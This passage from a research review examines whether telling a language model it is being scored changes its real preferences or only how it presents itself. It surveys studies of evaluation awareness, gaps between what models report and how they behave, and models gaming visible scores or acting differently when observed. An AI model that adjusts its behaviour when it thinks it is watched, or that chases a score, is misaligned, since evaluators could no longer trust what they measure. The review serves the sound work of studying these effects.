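If a model tends to pick whichever option looks better, an experimenter can offer it two that look equally good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable 98 personality statements would be in an adult, on a scale from 1 to 9. An optimization program then selected 30 pairs of statements that described different traits and whose ratings differed by at most 0.18. The nine models in the study answered as 50 invented characters with known personalities, under both the honest and the "fake good" instructions.

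When the models rated the statements one at a time, the instruction to impress produced a significant flattering shift in all 45 combinations of model and trait. When they compared the statements in matched pairs, it did so in only 4. The paired answers reflected the characters' assigned personalities somewhat less accurately, although most correlations stayed at 0.50 or above. Part of that loss may come from fewer answers, since 60 statements yield 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

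The researchers could check their scores because they had assigned the personalities. Nobody can check a model's own preferences this way. Matching also requires knowing what the model thinks the grader will admire. Writing poems and debugging code might seem equally admirable in an adult, but a model that believes a software company is scoring it might not expect the company to admire them equally.

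Matched pairs can also hide sincere changes. If a scoring notice really made a model more considerate and more diligent by the same amount, its choice between a considerate statement and a diligent one would hardly change. So if an effect disappears in matched pairs, that doesn't prove the original effect was fake. An effect that remains after matching is more informative, because a general pull towards desirable answers is unlikely to explain it.

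### Questions with no approved answer

An experimenter can also ask about choices where neither answer looks better, such as whether the model would rather alphabetize a list of rivers or a list of mountains. Results from Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models give less flattering answers about themselves on such questions. When asked about themselves instead of AI agents in general, the models they tested gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour and, on a knowledge test where a high score looks good, estimates that were 7 percentage points higher. Another test measured whether an applicant's demographic group affected the model's decisions. Its score was a difference that could go in either direction, so neither a high nor a low number was flattering, and the models' estimates for themselves and for AI agents in general were only 3 points apart. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis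 after seeing the test results, so the pattern doesn't confirm a prediction.

If a scoring notice changed a model's choice between rivers and mountains, the model would probably not be trying to look good. If the notice changed only the answers to questions with an approved answer, that would fit the presentation reading, but a model whose preferences really depend on being judged might also change its answers most on the questions where judgement matters most. Trivial questions are also a poor substitute for the ones an auditor cares about. A question like "would you admit a serious mistake or conceal it?" is hard to rephrase so that it has no approved answer.

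### Allowing "equal" and "depends"

Forced choices hide indifference, and Mahajan and colleagues tested how much this matters. They compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. The stated ranking came from the model's answers to abstract questions, and the revealed ranking came from the actions it selected across 3,000 written dilemmas. They compared the two using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

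| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Forced choice | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings. When they allowed such answers only in the abstract questions, weak preferences dropped out and the remaining ones matched the forced choices better. When they allowed them in the dilemmas too, many models answered neutrally so often that too few decisions remained for a reliable ranking. The same model can look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers the questionnaire allows. The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 shows that the preferences Llama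 volunteered agreed better with the actions it picked when it had to pick one, but not that Llama became more candid.

A neutral option would help to identify a model that has no preference between the choices, and so none for a scoring notice to change. But the experimenter has to report the neutral answers as well as the decisive ones. Suppose a model answers "poem" 40 times, "code" 10 times and "equal" 50 times without a notice, and 9, 11 and 80 times with one. The main effect of the notice is to make the model noncommittal. If the experimenter reported only the decisive answers, the share for poems would fall from 80% to 45%, which would look like a reversal even though the second figure rests on only 20 answers. The increase in "equal" answers could itself be self-presentation, since "equal" is a safe answer to give an examiner.

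### Asking about AI in general

People sometimes reveal their own views more freely when asked about others. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with twelve model entries (some were the same model with reasoning on and off) in nine tests of how well models predict their own behaviour. For each test, they correlated the predictions with measured behaviour across a range of situations.

All three types of question gave weak correlations. The average was 0.04 for direct questions about the model itself and 0.16 for questions about "capable AI agents in general". It was 0.22 for a paired comparison, which asked the model which of two situations would make it more likely to engage in the behavior in question. Neither of the two indirect types required the model to give its own conduct an incriminating rating.

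The generic answer is not reliably the model's honest self-report with the flattery removed. Flattery explains little of why self-reports fail to predict behaviour. Raising every self-report on a test by 15 percentage points, the average size of the flattering shift for harmful behaviour, would not change their correlation with behaviour, because the situations would stay in the same order. Switching to the generic question can also produce an overestimate. In the test of reward hacking, where a model could choose an answer it believed wrong because it carried more points, self-reports averaged 2 percentage points below the measured rate and generic reports averaged 31 points above it.

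The models' predictions about themselves and about AI agents also ranked the situations differently, correlating at only 0.43 even when the models saw the exact test questions. Blandfort and Pawar then tested whether a model's predictions about itself contained information specific to that model. If they did, the gap between its two predictions should have tracked how its behaviour differed from other models' behaviour. The correlations between the gap and the behavioural differences ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero.

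Removing the favourable bias therefore leaves a forecast about AI assistants in general, and we can't infer the model's own preference from it. For example, a model that likes poems more than most do could correctly answer that a typical assistant would rather debug.

The generic question might still be useful as a control. If a scoring notice changed a model's answers about a typical assistant as much as its answers about itself, the shift would be hard to attribute to the model's own preference.

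### Using several formats

A preference that appears in only one question format may be an effect of that format. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes in five formats, with five repeats of each. The outcomes included shutdown, repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations. One format was a forced choice, and another asked the model to predict such a choice. Two more offered the model points for accepting an outcome and recorded how intense the outcome was when the model stopped accepting. One of these described the intensity in numbers and the other in words. The last format asked directly how much of one outcome the model would trade for another.

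Hung then separated the ways in which models differed in their ranking of the outcomes. The part that stayed the same across formats had a variance of 0.0279, and the part that changed with the format had a variance of 0.1963. The format-dependent share was therefore

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%.

In simulated data with no format effect, the share exceeded 36.5% only one time in twenty. The generalizability coefficient estimates how much of the variance in a model's measured profile would recur with a new set of formats and repeats. It was 0.348 for the whole study and would be 0.051 for a single format used once. Reaching 0.80, a conventional standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats. Doubling the number of formats would raise the coefficient to 0.516, compared with only 0.378 for doubling the number of repeats.

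The 87.6% describes differences between models, so it leaves out any preference that all of them share, and it doesn't mean that seven-eighths of every reported preference is an artefact. It also comes from only five models. Hung excluded Claude, Llama and Hermes from this analysis because too many of their scores were missing. Claude, for example, refused 18.4% of the questions.

Some results held when the format changed. When Hung analysed each outcome separately, differences between models in their attitude to human oversight had a coefficient of 0.894, the only one above 0.80. Hung found no stable differences for deletion of the model's weights, memory, reduced computing power or leaving a distressing conversation.

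Agreement between formats is informative only if the formats differ substantially. Forced choices and predictions of those choices produced nearly identical rankings (a correlation of 0.99), but they ask almost the same question. Forced choices and the points format described in words correlated at −0.29, although Hung could not rule out that a wording error had reversed the points scale. None of the formats included a scoring notice, but the results suggest testing one in several dissimilar formats, because an effect that appeared in only one would be weak evidence of a changed preference.

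### Methods for people who fake

A *lie scale* is a set of statements so flattering that hardly anyone could honestly agree with them all. Someone who does is probably faking, and the researcher can discount their other answers. The Marlowe–Crowne scale, for example, includes "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) adapted this scale for language models by removing 17 statements about emotions, thoughts or real-world interactions that don't apply to them, which left 16.

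The flattering answers to the remaining statements may be true of a model, because developers train models to do things like admit mistakes. A lie scale relies on those answers being almost always false, so it may count an accurate description of the model's training as a lie. A model may also recognize such a well-known scale and avoid the answers that would be scored as lies.

The *bogus pipeline* is meant to prevent faking. Experimenters connect a person to an impressive machine and falsely claim that it detects lies. Someone who believes this has a reason to admit unflattering things before the machine exposes them. The method assumes that the person knows the truth and would be embarrassed to be caught hiding it.

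Telling a model that a detector will check its answers also tells it that it is being scored. This would replace a grader whose criteria are unknown with one that rewards answers that look honest, and a reward-seeking model might respond by confessing to faults it doesn't have. Blandfort and Pawar tried a gentler version, asking the model to say how it would actually act, not what the questioner might want to hear. They used this request wherever it had helped in preliminary tests, and the correlation for direct self-reports was still only 0.04.

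Other methods make each answer deniable, which helps only if the respondent knows the answer and is holding it back. In a *list experiment*, one group reports how many behaviours on a list apply to them, and another group does the same for a list with a sensitive behaviour added. The difference between the averages estimates how common that behaviour is without anyone having to admit to it. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with six of their models on four tests, and the resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour.

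*Bayesian truth serum* pays people for honesty even though the researcher can't check their answers. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The score for an answer is

log(actual frequency of the answer / average predicted frequency),

where the average is a geometric mean. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted earn a positive score. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain the idea with a question about exaggerating tax deductions. Suppose 40% of people say they have done it and the average prediction was 30%. "Yes" then scores ln(40/30), or about 0.29. "No" scores ln(60/70), or about −0.15.

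In theory, honesty is the best strategy because people treat their own case as evidence about others. Someone who has exaggerated deductions will think the practice more common than honest taxpayers do, and should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts on average. An honest taxpayer should likewise expect "no" to be more common than predicted. Both therefore maximize their expected score by telling the truth, although one of them will be wrong about which answer is more common than predicted.

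Weaver and Prelec tested the method on 133 people with a list of 72 names and terms, 24 of them invented. Some participants learned that the top third by truth-serum score would each earn $25. These participants claimed to recognize fewer of the invented items than the control group did, and about as many of the real ones. This held even when the researchers also offered 10 cents for every item a participant claimed to recognize.

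In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people whether they agreed with socially undesirable statements. Participants under the truth serum agreed less than the others, the opposite of what Neville and Williams had predicted, and paying part of the bonus halfway through to build trust didn't significantly help. This was a less direct test of honesty than Weaver and Prelec's, because Neville and Williams didn't know anyone's true attitudes, whereas Weaver and Prelec knew which items were fake. But Neville and Williams had fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and theirs was the second study of this kind to challenge the method.

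Several of the method's assumptions fail for a language model. The method needs respondents with different private opinions, but a hundred runs of one model share the same weights and differ only through random sampling. An experimenter could use different models instead, but their self-reports may contain little private information. On the test of demographic bias, the self-reports of the smaller models in Blandfort and Pawar's study had an average correlation of 0.74 with one another, but only 0.35 with the reporting model's own behaviour. The method also assumes that respondents want the highest score. A model can't spend a bonus, and if it does pursue the score, the instructions have created the same incentive to score well whose effect the experimenter wanted to remove.

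### What a questionnaire can rule out

An experimenter could repeat the poem-or-code study with the options in both orders, a neutral answer and several different formats. If the shift disappears once the order is balanced, the notice probably affected a habit of picking the first or second option. If the model nearly always answers "equal" in both conditions, the original forced choices were poor evidence of any preference. In either case, a few more prompts are enough for the experimenter to reject the survey's apparent finding that the model now prefers debugging.

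If the shift appears in all these checks, the notice has a broad effect on which option the model names. But either a changed preference or consistent self-presentation could produce that effect, and the total change in log-odds doesn't show how much each contributes. Matching the options for desirability would make ordinary flattery a less likely explanation, but the model could still be answering to suit a more specific idea of what this grader wants.

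Telling the model to ignore the notice doesn't separate preferences from self-presentation either. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes models that reported feeling better when a tool's description implied they should. When the prompt told them to disregard that language and report only on task outcomes, the effect persisted in Gemini and Grok. The paper considers two explanations, which would produce the same ratings. The description may have changed only the report, or it may have changed the model's internal processing, much as a placebo can change how a patient feels, and the report may have accurately reflected that change.

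## Do the model's choices and effort follow its changed answers?

If a scoring notice changes what a model prefers, the model's behavior should change too. An experimenter can test this by letting the model choose its next task, measuring how well it works, and attaching a penalty to one of the options. No published study seems to have done this both with and without a scoring notice. Several have addressed the more basic question of whether a model's reported preferences predict its behavior. Their results range from near-perfect agreement to none, depending largely on the task.

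### What each reading predicts

The model chose summarizing a report over inventing a riddle in 62% of trials without a scoring notice and in 81% with one. If the notice changed its preferences, the model should also pick more summaries when it chooses its next task, write them better relative to its riddles, and give up more for the chance to write them. If the notice changed only how the model presents itself, these changes should fade wherever nobody seems to be judging.

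The most useful choices are therefore those the model makes while the notice is in force but believes nobody will score. The prompt could tell the model that a grader will score its survey answers, but that between questions it may work on either task and nobody will read the result. Suppose the model chooses summaries in 60% of these breaks without the notice and 68% with it. The log-odds of choosing summaries have risen by 0.35, a little over a third of the 0.96 rise in the survey. If the breaks can serve as the anchor that the survey lacked, 0.35 is the change in preference.

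Collecting more data would help here, unlike in the survey. With 100 breaks in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from −0.23 to 0.93, so the preference might not have changed, or its change might account for nearly the whole shift. With 1,000 breaks in each, the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.53, which rules out both possibilities.

A shift that disappears in the breaks could still reflect a change in preference. Like the person who prefers algebra questions only in exams, the model might prefer summaries only for scored work. To test this, the experimenter could let the model choose which task to submit for scoring, without the grader learning that it had a choice. The grader then couldn't reward the choice itself, although the model might still pick summaries because it expects a higher score.

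Effort needs a different comparison, because a scoring notice may make a model work harder on everything. What matters is whether the gap between the two tasks changes:

change in relative effort = (summary − riddle, with the notice) − (summary − riddle, without it)

Suppose judges give both summaries and riddles 6 out of 10 without the notice, but give summaries 8 and riddles 7.5 with it. Summaries improved by only half a point more than riddles. The 1.5 points that both gained are not evidence that the model now prefers summaries.

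### Choices and advice

Models' stated preferences match their behavior most closely when they give advice about donations. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, five frontier models said which recipient they preferred in every pair from a list of 72. In separate queries, a user asked each model which recipient in each pair to give money to. The rankings based on stated preferences and on advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the amounts each model suggested correlated with its stated preferences at 0.80 to 0.91.

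Advice of this kind is close to a survey answer. A model could show the same agreement by naming the more respectable recipient whenever someone asks, without being otherwise disposed to help that recipient. The refusals in the same study are harder to explain this way. All five models more often refused to advise when they liked the recipients less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83), although nobody had asked them to express a preference by refusing. But some recipients might get both low rankings and refusals because they are controversial, so the correlations don't prove that the preferences caused the refusals.

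In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate out of 100 how motivated they were to do each of a set of tasks. In new sessions, the researchers gave the models pairs of tasks and told them to select one and do it. The models tended to select the task they had rated higher. When a model made the same selection twice, it had rated that task an average of 12 points above the other. The researchers stopped the model once it had made its selection, but until then it had every reason to expect that it would have to do the task.

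In the same study, Nahum and colleagues also put a short prefix before the task, such as a promise of a $1,000 reward or a warning that the task was probably too difficult and effort would make no difference. This is the closest thing here to an experiment with a scoring notice. The ratings and choices both moved in the intended direction. Models strongly avoided a task with the discouraging prefix and more often chose one that came with a reward or a threat of punishment. The ratings still predicted the choices when one of the two tasks had a prefix.

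This weakens the assumption that a single sentence can't change a model's preference. A scoring notice might change one too. But the discouraging prefix included the words "no point in trying hard", so a model that avoided the task may have been following that suggestion. The experiment also did nothing to make the models believe that their choices would not be judged, so both the ratings and the choices could have been responses to what the prompt seemed to call for.

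### Descriptions of general habits

Models are much worse at describing how they generally behave. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits that vary between language models, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them.

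The models' self-descriptions were stable, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but with only 25 models even that is compatible with no relationship. The human ratings agreed reasonably well with separate ratings by language models (0.51 on average), so poor measurement of the behaviour doesn't explain the low correlations.

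Contreras suggests that training after the initial text-prediction stage teaches models to describe themselves coherently as a "helpful assistant" without making their behaviour match. If so, models already do a good deal of self-presentation before anyone adds a scoring notice. But the study compares different models, and shows that the one that describes itself as most cautious need not behave most cautiously. It does not show whether a single model works more cautiously when a notice makes its answers more cautious.

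Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the questions and the behaviour more closely. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into statements about advice, such as that people should think before acting, and asked 25 models how much they agreed. They then wrote scenarios based on the same statements, and 2,262 of these scenarios passed human checks. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten human raters preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

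To compare models' self-reports with their advice, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenarios on which people were divided, so that a model couldn't simply follow an obvious norm. Every model placed itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. These results are less contradictory than they seem, because the instructions made the models commit to one option, and someone can believe in thinking before acting and still favour quick action in many close cases. But this doesn't explain why the self-reports also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice than others.

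Together with the donation results, these studies suggest that a model's self-report predicts its behavior better when it is about the same options the model will later face. So if a model changes its answer about summaries and riddles, an experimenter should follow up by offering it summaries and riddles, rather than looking for a change in something as broad as diligence or creativity.

### Effort

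A model can pick an option without giving anything up, so effort might seem a better sign of what it wants. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. Each model first made pairwise choices between outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people from one country or another. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted 94% of the choices set aside for checking, so the models' stated preferences were very consistent.

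The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each pair matched an entry written for an outcome in the top third of that model's own ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes. The table shows the average results for this comparison and three others.

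| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high vs. one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard vs. no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator vs. "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs. no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models worked no better for outcomes they had said they preferred. The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which leaves little room for a sizeable average effect. The models were capable of better work, since entries written under an instruction to try hard easily beat those written under the ordinary prompt. But when Zhou and Ackerman compared entries written for high-ranked outcomes with entries written under the ordinary prompt, the entries for high-ranked outcomes won 48.6% of the time. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference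 either.

The last row complicates the conclusion that the models' preferences don't motivate them. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and treated them as an outside cue. But a tendency to do worse work for a harmful project is a preference as this report uses the word, wherever it came from. It's fairer to conclude that the models' ranking of mostly worthy causes didn't predict their effort, but their aversion to clearly harmful ones did.

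*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* found similarly weak effects when it told models that correct answers to reading questions would let a user donate prize money to a named recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no relationship. Accuracy for the most and least preferred recipients differed by less than one percentage point. The study found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but it ran too few of these tasks to detect a small effect. The paper suggests that training models to be helpful may lead them to do well whoever benefits.

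Nahum and colleagues seem to contradict this, because models in their study did better on tasks for which they had reported more motivation. The correlations were 0.33 to 0.41 for overall performance and 0.31 to 0.44 for apparent effort. The results probably differ because Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed what the model would achieve by doing it well, whereas Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks. One task was to count from one to a billion. A model may rate that task low and do it badly simply because it can't do it. When the researchers asked the models to break down their ratings, some of the variation concerned mastery and fear of the task rather than interest.

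The prefixes avoid this problem because they changed the context but not the task. Discouraging prefixes lowered the ratings and made the work shorter and worse. Encouraging prefixes reliably raised the ratings but improved effort or performance only for some combinations of model and prefix. This fits the presentation reading, though the models may instead have had little room to improve because they were already working nearly as hard as they could on many tasks. The results for discouraging prefixes fit the preference reading better, but a model told that effort is pointless may work less because the prompt seems to permit it.

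Most of these effort scores came from language models acting as judges, which may share tendencies with the models they assess. In Contreras's study, models' self-descriptions of how well they adapt to and engage with the user correlated at 0.53 with language models' judgements but at only 0.18 with people's. An experiment on scoring notices should therefore include some human ratings or objective measures, especially because a notice can make work look more polished without improving it.

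A null result on effort is weak evidence about whether the model's preferences changed or only its self-presentation. If preferences rarely affect the quality of a model's work, a scoring notice could change a preference without changing the work. A relative improvement in one task would be more informative, because it would show that the change extended beyond the model's answer.

### Costs and real consequences

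Animal researchers measure how strongly an animal wants something by making it harder to get. Tagliabue and Dung applied this method to language models by making the favourite of four rooms of letters the most expensive to enter. In another condition, the room of disparaging remarks paid ten times as much as the favourite room. The table shows the average share of its letters that each model read in the favourite room. A model with no preference would read about 25% of its letters there.

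| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Disparaging room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.0% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4 kept returning to the topics it had said it liked, even when they cost more or paid less. This is some of the best evidence that a reported preference can guide what a model does even when acting on it costs coins, although it rests on ten sessions per condition. The cost was also small, since the model started with 200 coins and finished with at least 128 in every session with a recorded balance. It had no stated use for the coins, and it sometimes behaved as if it had run out when it had plenty left.

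The other two models show how easily a visible number can make a model's behavior diverge from its stated preferences. When the disparaging room paid most, Sonnet 4 still said it preferred philosophical letters but read almost twice as many disparaging ones. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, largely by walking in and out of the room that paid most. The coins bought nothing, so they functioned much like a score. The incentive changed what Sonnet 4 did more than what it said it liked, which is the reverse of what we would expect if a scoring notice changed only self-presentation. Experimenters therefore can't assume that a model's behavior will stay stable while only its reports change.

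Coins exist only inside the experiment, and a model may doubt that they matter. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes offering models things that developers would really provide, such as donations. The experimenter offers a choice between a guaranteed payment and a high chance of whatever inexpensive thing the model wants most, then adjusts the payment until the model is indifferent. Using this method with and without a scoring notice could show whether the notice makes a model demand a larger donation to give up writing summaries.

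The essay reports two attempts with Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to answer a question about the Stamp Act of 1765. It was offered either a $50 donation to a charity, with $5 extra for a good answer, or a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In the first attempt, it took the donation and named the Against Malaria Foundation, though the essay's summary names GiveDirectly, where the author sent the $55. In the second, it declined both options and said that choosing would just be pattern-matching on "what would a helpful AI say here".

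Two attempts can't establish a preference, and the conditions were far from neutral. The model had read a draft of the essay, so it knew why developers might want to discover its hidden wishes. The wording of the first attempt also mistakenly made the donation at least as good as the alternative. The refusal is no easier to interpret than the choice, because it might be candid, but a developer might also like to hear the model disclaim any interest in rewards. Redwood Research notes that, according to the summary of its reasoning, the model denied being a reward-seeker, which suggested that it saw such preferences as unwelcome.

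In an informal experiment, each of six older Claude models answered a question on a topic such as quantum mechanics or Buddhism, then divided ten further calls on that topic between itself and GPT-4o. The prompt included a promise that nobody would store or use the replies to those calls. It also included the whole script, with the code that would make the calls, to make the experiment's promises easier to believe. Each model did this 25 times per topic.

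The models divided the calls very differently. Claude 3 Sonnet split them evenly almost every time, while Claude 3.6 Sonnet kept most of them and always took the majority when the topic was recursive self-awareness. Claude 3 Opus sometimes gave every call to GPT-4o and sometimes assigned none to either model. In some explanations, the models still seemed concerned with appearances. Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, said it held back to avoid bias towards itself. In other explanations, a model claimed that its training would make its answers more useful, which is a reason to take the calls but doesn't show that it enjoys the topic.

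The promise covered only the later replies, not the decision about how to divide the calls. The code showed that the script would save each decision to a file and print a summary, so a model that read it carefully would have known that someone was collecting its choices. A test of the view that only self-presentation changes has to make the decision itself seem unobserved.

### Can conduct be a performance too?

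People change their behaviour when they know someone is studying them, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo propose a "synthetic" version for language models. If models show such an effect, a scoring notice could change their choices, their effort and the prices they accept for the sake of appearance. A model that has called debugging its favourite task might then choose debugging to look consistent. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge this possibility by stating their assumption that the models' movements reflect their goals and not a tendency to please people.

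Asking for the report and the choice in separate sessions, as the donation and motivation studies did, keeps the model from deliberately matching its choice to its earlier answer, because it can't see that answer. But it may still present itself the same way in both sessions. If it expects evaluators to admire practical work, it will say it prefers debugging in one session and choose debugging in the next.

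Some behaviour is harder to stage. Few models would display a preference by getting one reading question in two hundred wrong, or by refusing slightly more often when a particular recipient stood to gain. In the donation study, one model was more likely to cite a rule against cheating when it refused reading questions that would benefit its less preferred recipients. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* treats this as a case in which the stated reason may differ from the real one. If the model had been advertising its preference, it would more naturally have named the recipient as its reason. The study also minimised the models' reasoning, which left them less room to plan. Small side effects like these would be worth measuring with and without a scoring notice, though they may be too small to detect in an ordinary experiment.

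None of the experiments on choices or effort described here varied whether models were told they were being scored. The motivation study varied rewards, threats and discouragement, and the room experiment varied coins. Zhou and Ackerman told the models in every condition that they were in a competition, so they compared prizes while what amounted to a scoring notice stayed constant. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo did vary evaluation and observation, but they measured the language of a debate, not later choices. The private answers in Ghaffarizadeh and Izadkhah's debates come closer to an unobserved condition, but the experimenters still saw them, and the models gave up nothing by giving them.

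If a model kept up a performance in every later choice, whatever it had to give up, the performance would be hard to distinguish from a preference, and by the definition used here it would be one. Performance and preference would lead to different choices only when the model believes that nobody is judging it. An experimenter can promise this, but the model may have learned from its training that prompts offering free choices between tasks usually come from researchers. If it keeps choosing debugging after the promise, it may prefer debugging or it may not believe the promise, and the experimenter can't tell which from its choices alone.

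## Can reasoning traces and internal measurements show which change occurred?

A model's choices alone may not show whether its preferences changed or only its self-presentation, so it would help to know what the model was computing when it made them. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers who have a model's weights can also record the numbers it computes as it runs.

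### Reasoning traces

A *reasoning trace* is the text that a model writes before its final answer. In the poem-or-code case, a trace might include "The grader probably values practical work, so I should say debugging." This would be good evidence for the presentation reading, because the model gives the grader's taste as its reason for naming an option. A mention of the score alone is weaker evidence, because a model might also write "this will be scored, so I'd rather do something I can check," which is a reason to prefer debugging in the circumstances. A trace that doesn't mention scoring supports neither reading, since a model can respond to part of its prompt without writing about it.

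*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognizing an evaluation from saying so and from acting on it. In *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, Jonnalagadda (2026) compared what models said with what they did in 32,170 runs. One prompt, similar to a scoring notice, told the model "this is an evaluation" and that safety researchers would review the response and compare it with behaviour in deployment. The main outcome was the refusal rate, so the study is about caution rather than preferences.

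Across eight models and four kinds of task, the notice had no clear effect on refusals in any of the 32 combinations. Tests limited to safety or alignment prompts found effects in two of six models, in opposite directions. In the last of these tests, Qwen3 refused 5.4 percentage points more often with the notice and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 6.7 points less often. An earlier test found larger changes, 22 points up and 34 points down. These occurred on prompts where the models' traces didn't clearly acknowledge an evaluation either with or without the notice, so anyone relying on the traces would have missed them.

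The type of prompt predicted refusals more consistently. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had labelled prompts as either evaluations or ordinary use, and all six models refused the evaluation prompts more often, by 7.5 to 13 points. Something other than recognizing a test may explain this difference, because the two groups of prompts could also differ in topic, format or harmfulness.

Jonnalagadda also looked for a link between stated awareness of evaluation and refusal. In a first sample, Qwen3's refusals rose 22 points more on prompts where the notice led it to mention an evaluation than on prompts where it didn't. In a second sample, with the analysis fixed in advance, the difference was −1.7 points (95% confidence interval −17.5 to 13.9). The first result did not replicate, though a moderate effect is still possible. Measuring stated awareness is also error-prone, since a second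 model was used to search the traces for it and about one in six of the quotations that model gave as evidence did not appear in the trace.

A more direct test is to edit the trace. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), whose results Jonnalagadda summarizes, inserted or removed sentences recognizing an evaluation in the traces of eight open-weight models, then let the models continue. Some of the questions concerned moral dilemmas and political opinions, which resemble a preference survey more than refusals do. Inserting the sentences barely changed the answers (an effect size of at most 0.06, where 0.1 conventionally counts as small). Removing them had an effect size of at most 0.12. When a model brought up evaluation on its own, its answers differed by at most 3.7 points from those it gave when it didn't.

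These results suggest that the sentence about being tested often has little effect on the answer, though a model's recognition of the test could still affect the answer without appearing in the text. The results may not apply to every kind of behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) contrasts them with an experiment by Schoen and colleagues, in which similar edits changed how often models took covert actions.

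Models are also affected by who is asking, usually without acknowledging it. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) ran Claude models in the programming tool Claude Code with 280 user identities, including well-known AI figures, invented colleagues of theirs, celebrities and ordinary Americans. In one task, the model chose an action in a dilemma and said how confident it was that it would really act that way. Its confidence was 1.4 points lower on average for the well-known AI figures than for ordinary users, and 5 points lower for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character.

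Across all the tasks, the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials and evaluation in 1.5%. The researchers could see only summaries of this reasoning, which may have left out some mentions. But the confidence pattern also persisted with reasoning turned off. In a comparison of 24 models, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the newest Claude and GPT models hardly ever mentioned the user or an evaluation in their traces. Such mentions are also rare in other settings. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that, for 11 of 15 models, fewer than 5% of traces in every condition treated the task as an evaluation.

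A scoring notice is harder to overlook than an email address, so reasoning traces may be more informative about it. When Zhong and colleagues stated outright that the user worked in AI alignment, the models mentioned the user and evaluation much more often. Turning reasoning off also reduced the resulting shifts more, which suggests that the written reasoning contributed more to them.

### Training and checking a probe

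At each of its layers, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a concept from these numbers. To build one for happiness, researchers can record a model's activations while it writes happy and sad replies, then subtract one average from the other:

direction = average activation (happy) − average activation (sad)

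To score a new reply, researchers multiply each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the happy replies average (3, 1) and the sad ones average (1, 2), the direction is the difference between them, (2, −1). A new reply at (3, 2) then scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4. The happy average scores 5 and the sad average scores 0, so the new reply is near the happy end of the probe's scale.

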